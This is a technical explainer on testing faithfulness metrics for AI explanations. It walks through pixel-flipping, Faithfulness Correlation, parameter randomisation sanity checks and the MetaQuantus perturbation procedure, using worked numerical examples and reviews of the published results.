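# Testing whether faithfulness metrics for AI explanations react to a randomised model

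## Explanations, the metrics that score them, and why the metrics need testing

An explanation method takes a machine-learning model, an input and the model's output, and returns an account of what drove that output. If a neural network labels a photograph "cat", the account is usually a heatmap over the pixels. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have published many methods, which often produce different heatmaps for the same network and photograph. To choose between methods, researchers use faithfulness metrics. Each metric takes the explanation, the input and the model, and returns a single score for how closely the explanation matches what the output depends on.

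Someone then has to check the metric itself. One way is to multiply the network's weights by random noise, or add noise to the photograph, until the predicted label changes, and then see whether the metric's score changes too. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) built a general procedure around this idea in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. They use the term "meta-evaluation" for evaluating the metric instead of the explanation.

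### Attributions and faithfulness

The most studied kind of explanation is the attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its importance. Three features are enough to see what this involves. Take the linear model

$$f(x) = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$$

and the input x = (1, 3, 1). The output is 3 + 6 + 1 = 10. One natural attribution lists the three terms of that sum, (3, 6, 1). Another lists the weights, (3, 2, 1), which tell how fast the output climbs as each feature grows. The terms make feature 2 the most important, and the weights make it feature 1. Both ideas carry over to real networks. The method known as Gradient returns the derivative of the output with respect to each input feature, and for a linear model those derivatives are the weights. Multiplying each derivative by the feature's value gives the terms.

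Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the model's behaviour, on the working assumption that more important features affect the output more. It does not depend on whether the explanation looks sensible to a person. Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021) point out in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* that if a network has learned to recognise an object by its usual background, a heatmap that highlights the background is accurate, however odd it looks.

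### Two faithfulness metrics

Pixel-flipping, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, removes features one after another, starting with the one that the explanation ranks highest, and records the output after each step. Most networks cannot take an input with holes in it, so "removing" a feature means overwriting it with a fill value such as zero, black or the dataset's average. Write $\hat{y}_i$ for the output after step i and $p_i$ for the share of features gone by then. The score is the area under the output curve:

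$$\mathrm{PF} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{\hat{y}_i + \hat{y}_{i+1}}{2}\,(p_{i+1} - p_i)$$

A lower area is better, since a faithful explanation ranks the features that matter first and the output drops early. In the linear example, with zero as the fill value, ranking by the terms (3, 6, 1) means removing feature 2, then 1, then 3. The output goes 10, 4, 1, 0, and the area is (7 + 2.5 + 0.5)/3 = 3.33. Ranking by the weights (3, 2, 1) means removing feature 1 first, then 2, then 3. The output goes 10, 7, 1, 0, and the area is 4.33. The worst possible order gives 6.67.

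Faithfulness Correlation comes from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. It draws random subsets S of the features, all of one size. For each subset it adds up the attributions $e_i$ and measures how far the output falls when fill values b replace those features. The score is the correlation between the two quantities across subsets:

$$\mathrm{FC} = \operatorname{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} e_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{S \to b})\Big)$$

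A higher score is better, and 1 is perfect. The linear example has only three subsets of size two. Removing features 1 and 2 lowers the output by 9, removing 1 and 3 lowers it by 4, and removing 2 and 3 lowers it by 7. The terms for each subset add up to the same amounts, so they score 1.00. The weights add up to 5, 4 and 3, and score 0.40.

Both metrics give the terms a better score than the weights here, but they rank two made-up attributions, (19, 20, 1) and (1, 20, 2), differently. The first has the right order but puts feature 1 almost level with feature 2. The second puts features 1 and 3 in the wrong order but keeps feature 2 well ahead of both.

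| Attribution | Pixel-flipping (lower is better) | Faithfulness Correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Terms (3, 6, 1) | 3.33 | 1.00 |
| Weights (3, 2, 1) | 4.33 | 0.40 |
| (19, 20, 1) | 3.33 | 0.83 |
| (1, 20, 2) | 4.00 | 0.90 |

Pixel-flipping uses only the order of the features, so (19, 20, 1) ties with the best attribution in the table. Faithfulness Correlation also uses the sizes of the attributions and scores (1, 20, 2) higher. Both calculations are correct. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) offers a way to locate such differences by splitting a faithfulness measure into the altered inputs it compares with the original, the rule for what counts as a favourable response, and the way it aggregates the results. Pixel-flipping and Faithfulness Correlation differ in all three. The choice of fill value also affects the result.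 If feature 2 is overwritten with 2 instead of 0, removing it causes a drop of only 2 points instead of 6, so feature 1 becomes the one to remove first.

These two metrics are among many. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature up to January 2025 and found 362 sources that had proposed a metric for explanations or a variant of one. They sorted the metrics into 41 groups and labelled each group by which of seven qualities it rewards in an explanation, such as brevity, plausibility to humans and stability under small changes. The most common quality is fidelity, their word for faithfulness, which 18 of the 41 groups reward directly and 3 more reward in part.

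The review also grades metrics by how much they interfere with what they evaluate. The least invasive need only the explanation. Others involve observing the model's outputs, altering the input or altering the model, and the most demanding need special data or a special set-up. Both of the metrics above alter the input. The review has a group for "unguided" perturbation, and the companion website from DFKI, the German research centre behind the review, places the work of Bhatt and colleagues with metrics that compare attributions against the change in output. The "guided" group is much larger, with 75 sources against 10. Pixel-flipping seems to belong there, since the explanation determines the order of removal. However, all seven qualities describe explanations rather than metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues ran no experiments on the metrics, and they leave the question of when metrics agree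 or contradict each other to future work.

### Disagreement on real networks

The disagreement in the table is contrived, but Hedström and colleagues open with a real one. They trained a ResNet-9, a small image network, to read handwritten digits pasted onto photographic backgrounds, and it reached 98% accuracy. They explained its predictions with three methods: Gradient; Integrated Gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one; and GradCAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network. Then they scored the three methods with pixel-flipping and Faithfulness Correlation. Gradient ranked first on one metric and last on the other. A practitioner who had run only one metric would have had a clear recommendation and no sign that it depended on the choice of metric.

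A larger benchmark suggests that this result was not due to chance. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by the area under the removal curve, using six convolutional networks and four image datasets. They removed pixels either most relevant first, as in pixel-flipping, or least relevant first, in which case a good explanation should keep the output high for as long as possible. The rankings agreed strongly (a rank correlation above 0.8) in 2 of 18 comparisons between networks, 5 of 18 between datasets and none of 9 between the two removal orders.

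Some of these figures are stronger evidence of a problem with the metrics than others. Rankings that differ between networks may be correct, because a method could suit one network better than another. The disagreement between the two removal orders is harder to justify, because the network, the images and the explanations are all the same. The disagreement is also not just noise, since the rankings hardly changed when Duan and colleagues compared them at different stages of a single training run.

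### The missing ground truth

People measure a classifier's error rate by comparing its outputs with labels on the test images, but no such labels exist for explanations. Writing such a label would require knowing how the network reached its output, and anyone who knew that would not need the explanation. A person annotating a photograph can outline the cat, but the outline records what the person considers relevant, and the network may have used something else. Dembinsky and colleagues found that comparison with annotated or synthetic answers is nonetheless the most frequently proposed strategy, with 119 sources.

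Even when a model is fully transparent, its output may not have a single correct explanation. The thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) argues this for some models and inputs by contrasting two standards. Shapley values divide the credit for an output among the features, while minimal sufficient subsets are the smallest sets of features that are enough on their own to produce the output. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two features is present, and an input has both. Shapley values give each feature half the credit, but under the other standard either feature alone is a complete explanation.

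Hedström and colleagues point out that a metric scores an explanation, which is itself derived from a model and an input. Since nobody can verify the explanation, nobody can verify the score either. They call this the Challenge of Unverifiability. It rules out a direct test of a metric's validity, meaning whether the metric measures what its designers intended. Researchers can still test its reliability, meaning whether it behaves consistently, and a valid metric has to be reliable.

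Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) had already taken this route in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. (A saliency map is an attribution over pixels.) In early experiments they had tried to create ground truth with rule-generated images, but this limited them to very simple models, and the results did not carry over to more complex ones. They therefore borrowed from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. They treated the saliency methods as a battery of tests given to the network, the metric as the scoring scheme, and each image as a rater who administers the tests. The analogy leads to three checks, which are whether different images rank the methods the same way, whether the scores of different methods rise and fall together from image to image, and whether different metrics agree about the same maps.

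They ran the checks on one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with four saliency methods and an edge detector for comparison. For the first check they used Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between images and $D_e$ the disagreement that chance would produce. An alpha of 1 means identical rankings on every image, and 0 means rankings no better than random. Researchers often treat values under 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value that Tomsett and colleagues obtained was 0.48, and it owed something to the edge detector, which came out reliably poor. Without it the figure was 0.37.

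The second check gave average correlations from 0.13 to 0.67, depending mostly on the metric. In the third, removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first ranked the methods in opposite orders. The edge detector was among the best scorers when the least relevant pixels were removed first, although it doesn't use the network. Another metric, closely related to Faithfulness Correlation, correlates each pixel's attribution with the change in output when only that pixel is altered. Its scores correlated only weakly with the most-relevant-first scores, at 0.00 to 0.34. Scores from a single metric under two fill values, the dataset average and random colours, correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77.

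Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one task, which they say can show only that such metrics can be unreliable, so they advise users to repeat the checks on their own data. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adapts two of the three checks for newer metrics. On the first check, even a perfect metric would get a low alpha if Gradient really were the best method for one photograph and GradCAM for the next, because its rankings would differ between images. Agreement across images therefore reflects both the metric's behaviour and real differences between the images, and Tomsett and colleagues concede that the effects of model, method and metric are hard to separate.

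### Disturbing what can be checked

Controlled perturbations get around part of this difficulty. Nobody can verify the explanation or its score, but the test images have labels and anyone can see what the network predicts. Hedström and colleagues therefore keep the explanation method and the metric fixed and change only the input or the model. They use the prediction to judge how severe the change was, classing it as minor if the prediction stays the same and disruptive if it changes.

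After randomising a model, researchers can check whether the explanation changes or whether the metric's score changes, and the two checks are easy to confuse. The first tests the explanation method, as in the well-known parameter randomisation test, and the second tests the metric. In the linear example, replacing the weights with the arbitrary values (1, −1, 4) changes the terms to (1, −3, 4). This is a completely different explanation, but its terms still add up to the fall in output for every subset, so Faithfulness Correlation stays at 1.00. If a faulty method ignores the new weights and still returns (3, 6, 1), the explanation doesn't change, but its Faithfulness Correlation drops from 1.00 to almost exactly −1. The two checks are also easy to confuse because researchers use the parameter randomisation test to score explanations, which makes it a metric in its own right, and Hedström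 and colleagues include it among the metrics they test.

Two earlier papers had already used randomness to support a new metric. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, randomised the explanation. Their metric cuts an image into coherent segments, overwrites them from most to least relevant, and takes the area above the output curve, so higher is better. They reasoned that a good metric should be able to reject the hypothesis that an explanation is no better than a random choice of segments. They ran a paired t-test on forty images, with a gradient-based method called Saliency as the explanation. When segments or pixels were filled with the average colour, the p-value was 0.0000036 for IROF and 0.043 for pixel-flipping. With black, it rose to 0.12 for IROF and 0.062 for pixel-flipping, so changing the fill colour took IROF from the strongest of the five variants in their table to the weakest.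 Rieger and Hansen write that all the p-values are below 0.05, but their own table contradicts this. The test also depends on Saliency beating chance, because if it doesn't, a correct metric would fail to separate Saliency from a random choice.

Arias-Duart and colleagues tested their metric, Focus, by randomising the model. Focus uses a two-by-two mosaic of photographs, two of them from the class that the explanation is about, and measures the share of positive attribution that lands on those two. An explanation that distributes attribution at random should score 0.5. On 2,812 mosaics of cats and dogs, GradCAM averaged 0.94 with a trained VGG16 and 0.49 with a fully randomised one. Randomising only the top layer lowered the average to about 0.5 in three architectures.

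Focus reacted very clearly to randomisation when tested with GradCAM, but it would have seemed not to react with some other explanation methods. On the same trained VGG16, Integrated Gradients scored 0.51 and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, scored 0.50, so neither score had more than a little room to fall. A metric's reaction can depend on the explanation method, which is a reason to test it with several.

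Both papers covered only the response to randomness. Hedström and colleagues set two requirements for any metric that takes a model, an input and an attribution. The first is noise resilience, which means that after a minor perturbation the scores should stay about the same and the ranking of explanation methods should not change. The second is adversary reactivity, which means that after a disruptive perturbation the scores should get worse. The word "adversary" is slightly misleading, since there is no attacker, only randomness strong enough to change the prediction. A metric has to meet both requirements, because one that gave every explanation the same score would be perfectly resilient but would not react to disruption.

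## Randomising a model and what survives it

Researchers test whether a metric reacts to disruption by disrupting a model, usually by replacing its weights with random values or adding enough noise to overwhelm them. There are at least six ways to disrupt a model. Any of them can change its predictions, but they leave different parts of the trained network intact.

| Scheme | What it destroys | What it leaves |
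|---|---|---|
| Re-initialise every weight | Everything the network learned | The architecture |
| Cascade from the output layer down | The classifier first, the feature detectors last | Trained lower layers, until the final steps |
| Re-initialise one layer | That layer's contribution | All other layers, and any connection that bypasses this one |
| Multiply each weight by noise | Exact values, and more and more signs as the noise grows | Zeros, and roughly which weights are large |
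| Redraw each layer with its trained mean and variance | Which connection has which weight | The typical size of the weights in each layer |
| Train on shuffled labels | The link between images and labels | A trained network that has memorised its examples |

Re-initialising a network means drawing new weights from the kind of distribution used to set its weights before training. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used a narrow normal distribution around zero and got the same results with a uniform one. They also ran the cascade from the output downwards, which took 17 steps on the image network Inception v3. Halfway through, trained feature detectors feed into layers with random weights. A cascade from the input upwards instead leaves a trained classifier working on the output of random layers.

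Hedström and colleagues multiply the weights by noise in their Model Perturbation Test. The perturbation can be minor or disruptive, depending on the noise's standard deviation. If the noise is normal and centred on 1, about 2% of the weights change sign at a standard deviation of 0.5, 16% at 1 and 31% at 2. Redrawing the weights with the trained mean and variance has no such setting, but it keeps signals at roughly their usual strength as they pass through the layers, whereas very small new weights can make them fade. Shuffling a layer's weights is similar, since it keeps every value but moves it to a new position. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) describes its randomisation test as shuffling.

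Training on shuffled labels produces the oddest of the six randomised models. Adebayo and colleagues permuted the training labels and trained a network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. The network's weights are far from random, but they don't reflect what a cat, for example, looks like.

### The parameter randomisation test

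Adebayo and colleagues tested whether popular explanation methods depend on the model at all. An edge detector marks sharp transitions in a photograph without using a model, yet its output can look a lot like a saliency map. The researchers therefore computed saliency maps for a trained network and for randomised versions of it. If the maps are similar, the method can't help anyone debug the model, because its output depends little on what the network learned.

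They ran the test on Inception v3 with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing. They compared the maps in four ways:

- Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels, with the signs of the attributions kept.
- The same correlation on absolute values, which treats strong evidence against a class like strong evidence for it.
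- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch.
- A correlation between histograms of gradients, which record the edges in each map.

As a calibration, they compared Gradient maps for 50 images with random masks. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

Gradient and GradCAM passed the test, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of Gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided GradCAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the GradCAM map. The maps from the two methods that failed hardly changed on any architecture or dataset, however much of the network was random. For a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation maps for trained and fully random weights were virtually indistinguishable.

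For Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input (the derivative times the pixel value), signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the other three measures stayed high. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. When the model was trained on shuffled labels, many of the two methods' attributions changed sign, but the shape of the digit was still visible.

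The choice of measure matters even for the methods with clear verdicts. On Inception v3, GradCAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM are all among the least changed methods when measured by SSIM. It would therefore be hard to pass GradCAM and fail the other two using SSIM alone.

In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020), Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues applied the test to explanations that justify a prediction by showing the most similar training example. They ranked the training examples by similarity, once with a trained network and once with a random one, and required a low correlation between the two rankings. Seven of fourteen similarity measures passed, but passing was little indication of quality. The Fisher kernel passed but picked an example from the predicted class only 23% of the time, while a cosine similarity over all hidden layers failed but picked one 87%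 of the time.

### What the architecture, the input and the task contribute

A map can survive randomisation without the method being at fault, because weights are only one of the things that shape it. Adebayo and colleagues show this for the architecture with a tiny network. It slides a single 3 × 3 filter w over a grey image, sets negative responses to zero (the usual ReLU operation) and adds up the rest. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. The derivative of the output f at a pixel away from the border is then

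$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

In an evenly coloured region, all the a's are the same, so every pixel gets the same derivative. Near an edge, the pattern of ones and zeros changes, which changes the derivative. This doesn't require training, so even Gradient, which passed the test, highlights edges when the filter is random.

The input contributes more directly. In the linear example from the previous section, the input was (1, 3, 1) and feature 2 was the most important, judged by the terms of the sum. If we replace the trained weights with three random ones drawn from one normal distribution around zero, feature 2 still has the largest term in absolute value in about 71% of draws, because its value is 3 and the others are 1. Gradient × Input also multiplies by the input, and Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference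 between the input and a blank baseline.

The first dispute about the test centred on this multiplier. An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), had reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. *A Note about*, a reply by Sundararajan and Taly (2018), traced the result for Integrated Gradients to two choices in the analysis. One was to drop the signs of the attributions. The other concerned the black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of an MNIST image. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all of them exactly zero, whatever the network, and two otherwise random maps that share zeros at half of their pixels already have a rank correlation above 0.8.

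When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the non-black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, close to what they got by multiplying the same image by two sets of random numbers. When they kept the signs instead, it fell to zero. They added that this does not make the method trustworthy. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* replaced the workshop paper and reports the correlations both with and without signs, which is why the result for Integrated Gradients is split.

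In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the multiplier's effect by removing it. On Inception, this roughly halved the SSIM of Integrated Gradients after randomisation. On BERT, a language model they had trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, attributions changed as soon as the first layer was randomised, with or without the multiplier. BERT receives each word as a long list of numbers, and the word's importance is the sum of the attributions for those numbers. Positive and negative attributions largely cancel in that sum, so a method's result on photographs doesn't carry over to text.

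Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the tasks. A digit is the only thing in an MNIST image, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and a correct explanation would highlight it in both cases. They built tasks where this can't happen. In one, they pasted two photographs side by side, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. Their evidence consists of example maps that they compared by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. But a method that ignored the weights could not have produced different maps for the two networks, so I think the objection succeeds on this point.

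### What the lower layers pass on

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a contradiction between two kinds of test. Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) both do badly when the network is randomised from the top. LRP passes the output score back through the network and divides it at each unit among the inputs that contributed. Binder and colleagues also ran a test related to pixel-flipping, in which they replaced the highest-ranked patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred ones. In that test, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat Gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients on all three networks they tried.

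Their explanation begins by splitting the partly randomised network in two:

$$f(x, \theta_R) = g(\phi(x), \theta_R)$$

Here φ stands for the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and g for the upper layers, whose weights $\theta_R$ are random. If φ does not respond to some pixel, such as one in a patch of smooth lake, then g cannot respond to it either, whether its weights are trained or random. A faithful explanation should therefore give that pixel a score near zero for both networks. The two explanation maps share these unimportant regions, so their similarity cannot fall to zero unless the explanation is wrong about one of the networks.

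Binder and colleagues kept a trained VGG-16 intact up to layer 12, randomised everything above it with five different seeds, and explained the score of the true class with LRP. In photographs of a church, a golf ball and a man with a fish, the same structures stood out before and after randomisation: the face and hat, the outline of the fish, the flagstick, the ball and the hole. The lake, the skin and the grass stayed unimportant. They then explained the activations at layer 12 without any of the layers above and found much the same pattern. The experiment covers only three photographs, but it traces the surviving structure to the layers that were not randomised.

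Unresponsive pixels are only part of the story, because strongly activated regions also tend to remain important. Take one unit in the first random layer. It receives a set $X_L$ of large activations and a set $X_S$ of small ones, and each large activation is at least K times as big as any small one. The new weights come from a normal distribution around zero. If the large activations make a positive total contribution, the probability that the small ones match or exceed it is at most

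$$P = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{K}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{|X_S|}{|X_L|}}$$

With equally many large and small activations and K = 10, this is about 3%. With nine small activations for every large one, it rises to 9%. Both figures are low because, although both totals are random, the total over the large activations varies much more and so is usually further from zero. Many explanation methods, including Gradient × Input, Shapley values and a common form of LRP, assign more importance to an input that contributes more to a unit. They will therefore keep highlighting the regions that were strongly active in the last trained layer.

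The theorem covers a single unit, and its extension to a whole network relies on examples like the VGG-16 maps. But Binder and colleagues checked the theorem's premise by estimating the probabilities from the activations of three trained networks over 1,000 images, and the values were generally low.

Some architectures preserve even more. A residual network such as ResNet-34 has skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. Because the model's behaviour was mostly unchanged, the LRP map barely changed either. Only the small part of the map that ran through the randomised weights was different.

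### Why noisy explanations do well

If faithful explanations keep some similarity, a method that scores near zero needs another account. Binder and colleagues find it in the formula for SSIM, which multiplies two factors for each pair of matching patches A and B. One factor compares the average values of the patches, and the other compares their patterns:

$$s = \frac{2\operatorname{cov}(A,B) + c}{\operatorname{var}(A) + \operatorname{var}(B) + c}$$

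where c is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and s almost vanishes, which takes the whole product down with it. For maps scaled from 0 to 1, a typical c is 0.0009, so with a variance of 0.04 in each patch s is about 0.01. Among all pairs of maps whose covariance is not negative, none can do better than this. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for a normalised squared distance.

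A simple case shows how this distorts comparisons. Suppose each map consists of a signal that randomisation leaves untouched, plus noise that differs between the two networks. The correlation between the two maps is then the signal's share of the total variance. With equal amounts of signal and noise it is 0.5, and with nine times as much noise as signal it is 0.1. The method looks very sensitive to the weights, although its signal has not changed. In deep ReLU networks, gradients behave much like noise from one pixel to the next, which makes Gradient in particular look more sensitive. There was already a hint of this problem in the calibration by Adebayo and colleagues, where a method that returned a new random mask every time would have come out as almost perfectly sensitive.

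Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should depend on the weights. They conclude that the similarity score can indicate only whether randomisation had an effect, and should not be used to rank the methods that pass. The conference version, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023), softens the abstract's claim that people overestimate the test but keeps the conclusion.

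### Two repairs and their results

The workshop paper *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two new versions of the test. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber et al., 2024) described both more fully.

The smooth version reduces noise in the explanations by averaging them over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input. It then compares the trained and randomised networks, working from the input layer up. On ImageNet, averaging raised the SSIM of gradient-based methods considerably and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation or one variant of LRP, as one would expect if noise had made the gradient-based methods look better than they were. But the largest gap between methods shrank only modestly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

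The efficient version drops the comparison between maps. It sorts the attributions of each map into 100 bins, computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, and reports the relative rise after full randomisation:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i \log p_i$$

Here e is the explanation of the trained network, ê is the explanation of the random one, and $p_i$ is the share of attributions in bin i. If the entropy rises from 2 for e to 3 for ê, the score is 0.5. The idea is that a random network's output carries less information, so a faithful explanation of it should look more disordered. A method that returns noise for both networks scores about zero, because its entropy is already high for the trained one.

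Under this version, Guided Backpropagation ranked above Gradient and SmoothGrad, whereas the original test had ranked it below them. No method was best on every task. A purely random attribution, included as a control, scored lower than it had under the original test, as it should. But in some settings GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a variant of LRP scored slightly lower than the random attribution. The entropy also doesn't depend on where the attributions are. If randomisation moved every attribution to a different pixel without altering the values, the histogram would be identical and the score would be zero, even though the explanation had changed.

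Hedström and colleagues also tested all three versions with their own meta-evaluation, which combines noise resilience and adversary reactivity in one score from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. They used four combinations of network and dataset and four sets of explanation methods, which gave sixteen settings. The gains over the original were small, with average scores of 0.65 for the efficient version, 0.62 for the smooth one and 0.61 for the original. The original never scored best, but it beat one of its replacements in half of the settings.

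They also report that all the explanation methods changed to some degree when the model was randomised. If the test is read as a yes-or-no check, as Binder and colleagues recommend, every method passes, including Guided Backpropagation, so the test rules out very little.

### Measuring the disruption

A faithfulness metric's score depends on both the explanation and the model, so anything in either that survives randomisation can keep the score from changing. If a metric hardly reacts to a randomised network, the metric may be insensitive, or the network may still respond to the same pixels as before. Distinguishing these two cases requires measuring how much the network changed.

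Accuracy is a poor measure of how much randomisation disrupts a model. Hedström and colleagues randomised VGG-16 and ResNet-18 layer by layer, starting from either the input or the output. In both directions, accuracy fell to about 0.001, which is chance level for 1,000 classes, after a single layer. The two disruptions were therefore equally large by accuracy, but the explanations changed faster when randomisation began at the input. They also found that randomising the first layer altered the explanations of both a middle layer and the output layer, while randomising the last layer altered only those of the output layer, and by less than randomising the first layer did.

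A recent application shows how hard a result is to interpret without such a measure. Distance Explainer produces maps that explain why a network places two images near each other or far apart. When its developers shuffled the weights of one layer at a time, the correlation with the original map was about 0.1 for three of the layers and 0.92 for the fourth. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the method is insensitive to that fourth layer or whether shuffling it made little difference to the distance being explained.

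A metric can also react strongly for reasons that have little to do with the explanation. Kokhlikyan and colleagues computed infidelity, a faithfulness metric, during the cascade on Inception. Infidelity measures the squared gap between the change in output that the attributions imply and the change that actually occurs, so lower is better. For Integrated Gradients, averaged over ten images, the score appeared to improve when only the output layer was random, falling from 2.8 to 0.06. It rose to 1,234 after one more block and 12.7 million after another, then fell to 6,237 before ending at 1.4 million.

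These swings are less informative than they look. Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested the attributions against the full change in the model's output from the baseline to the input. Integrated Gradients attributions add up to that change by construction, whether the network is trained or random, so an exact calculation would give zero at every step. They attribute the increase to the random network being less smooth, which makes the numerical approximation of the integral less accurate. On BERT, the same average stayed around 10⁻¹⁷ throughout.

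A better measure of disruption would look at how randomising the model changes the effect of removing features, as the linear example shows. The trained weights were (3, 2, 1), the output was 10, and removing pairs of features lowered it by 9, 4 and 7. Suppose one random draw gives the weights (2, 3, −1). Every weight is different and one has changed sign, but the output is still 10, and the same removals now lower it by 11, 1 and 8. The trained model's explanation, (3, 6, 1), would still get a Faithfulness Correlation of 0.99. With the previous section's draw, (1, −1, 4), it scored almost −1. Both draws replaced all the weights, but only the previous section's draw changed which removals lowered the output most.

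The predicted label is a better guide to how much the model has been disrupted than the number of randomised weights, but it can understate or overstate the disruption. A fully random network with ten classes will sometimes predict the original label by chance, and a slight disruption can flip the label if two class scores were nearly tied. For a metric based on removing features, the more direct check is to remove the same features in both the original and randomised networks and correlate the changes in output. If the correlation is close to 1, randomisation has barely changed the behaviour that the metric measures, so the metric's score should stay about the same.

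## How the reaction test is run and scored

Hedström and colleagues still rely on the predicted label. Their procedure, MetaQuantus, adds noise to the input or the model, recomputes the explanations and their scores, and turns the differences into four numbers between 0 and 1, two for noise resilience and two for adversary reactivity. The metric's overall result is the mean of these four numbers.

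### Minor and disruptive perturbations

Let ŷ be the class that the network predicts for the original input and y′ the class that it predicts after the perturbation. The perturbation is minor if

$$\lVert \hat{y} - y' \rVert \le \epsilon$$

for some ε much smaller than 1, and disruptive if the distance is greater than ε. For a classifier this is simpler than it looks. Each class has a whole number as its label, so two labels are either identical or at least 1 apart, and all that counts is whether the predicted class changes.

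A perturbation is classed as minor or disruptive by whether it changes the network's prediction, regardless of how much noise is added. Reducing a photograph to static is therefore a minor perturbation if the network still predicts "cat". A change too small to see is disruptive if it turns "cat" into "dog", and attackers know how to construct such changes. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that someone could exploit the definitions in this way, but they see no practical reason to do so, because people run the procedure to find a metric they can rely on.

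The definition also works when a photograph can have several labels. The prediction is then a list of zeros and ones, with one entry per class. If the network first predicts a cat and a sofa and then only a cat, the distance is 1 and the perturbation is disruptive, even though one of the two labels is unchanged. Regression is harder because someone has to choose an ε for the task to determine whether a change is minor. For example, a network's predicted price for a house might move from 300,000 to 303,000 after some noise is added, and whether that change is minor depends on ε. Hedström and colleagues leave this to future work.

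### Adding the noise

The Input Perturbation Test adds a separate random number to every pixel, drawn from a uniform distribution:

$$\hat{x} = x + \delta, \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{U}(\alpha, \beta)$$

Hedström and colleagues give example noise ranges of −0.001 to 0.001 for resilience and 0 to 1 for reactivity, and they clip these bounds to the range of values in the test set. The disruptive 0-to-1 noise raises pixel values by 0.5 on average, as well as making the picture grainy, because it is not centred on zero.

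The Model Perturbation Test multiplies every weight by its own random factor, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1:

$$\hat{\theta} = \theta \cdot \nu, \qquad \nu \sim \mathcal{N}(1, \sigma^2)$$

The example settings for the standard deviation σ are 0.001 and 2.0. When σ is 0.001, a weight of 0.2 typically changes by about 0.0002. When σ is 2.0, the same weight ends up between −0.2 and 0.6 about two-thirds of the time.

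These settings are only starting points. Hedström (2024), in *Tutorial INVICTA Spring School 2024*, used quite different disruptive noise with ResNet-18 and ImageNet.

| Test | Setting in the original paper | Setting in the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Input, resilience | −0.001 to 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Input, reactivity | 0 to 1 | 3.0 |
| Model, resilience | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.001 |
| Model, reactivity | σ = 2.0 | σ = 0.5 |

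The two values of σ for reactivity are far apart, and the larger one reverses the sign of many more weights. The test depends on the noise having the intended effect on the predictions, so anyone running it should compare the labels before and after each draw. If the disruptive noise leaves many labels unchanged, or the minor noise changes some, the setting doesn't suit that model and the images with those labels don't meet the definition.

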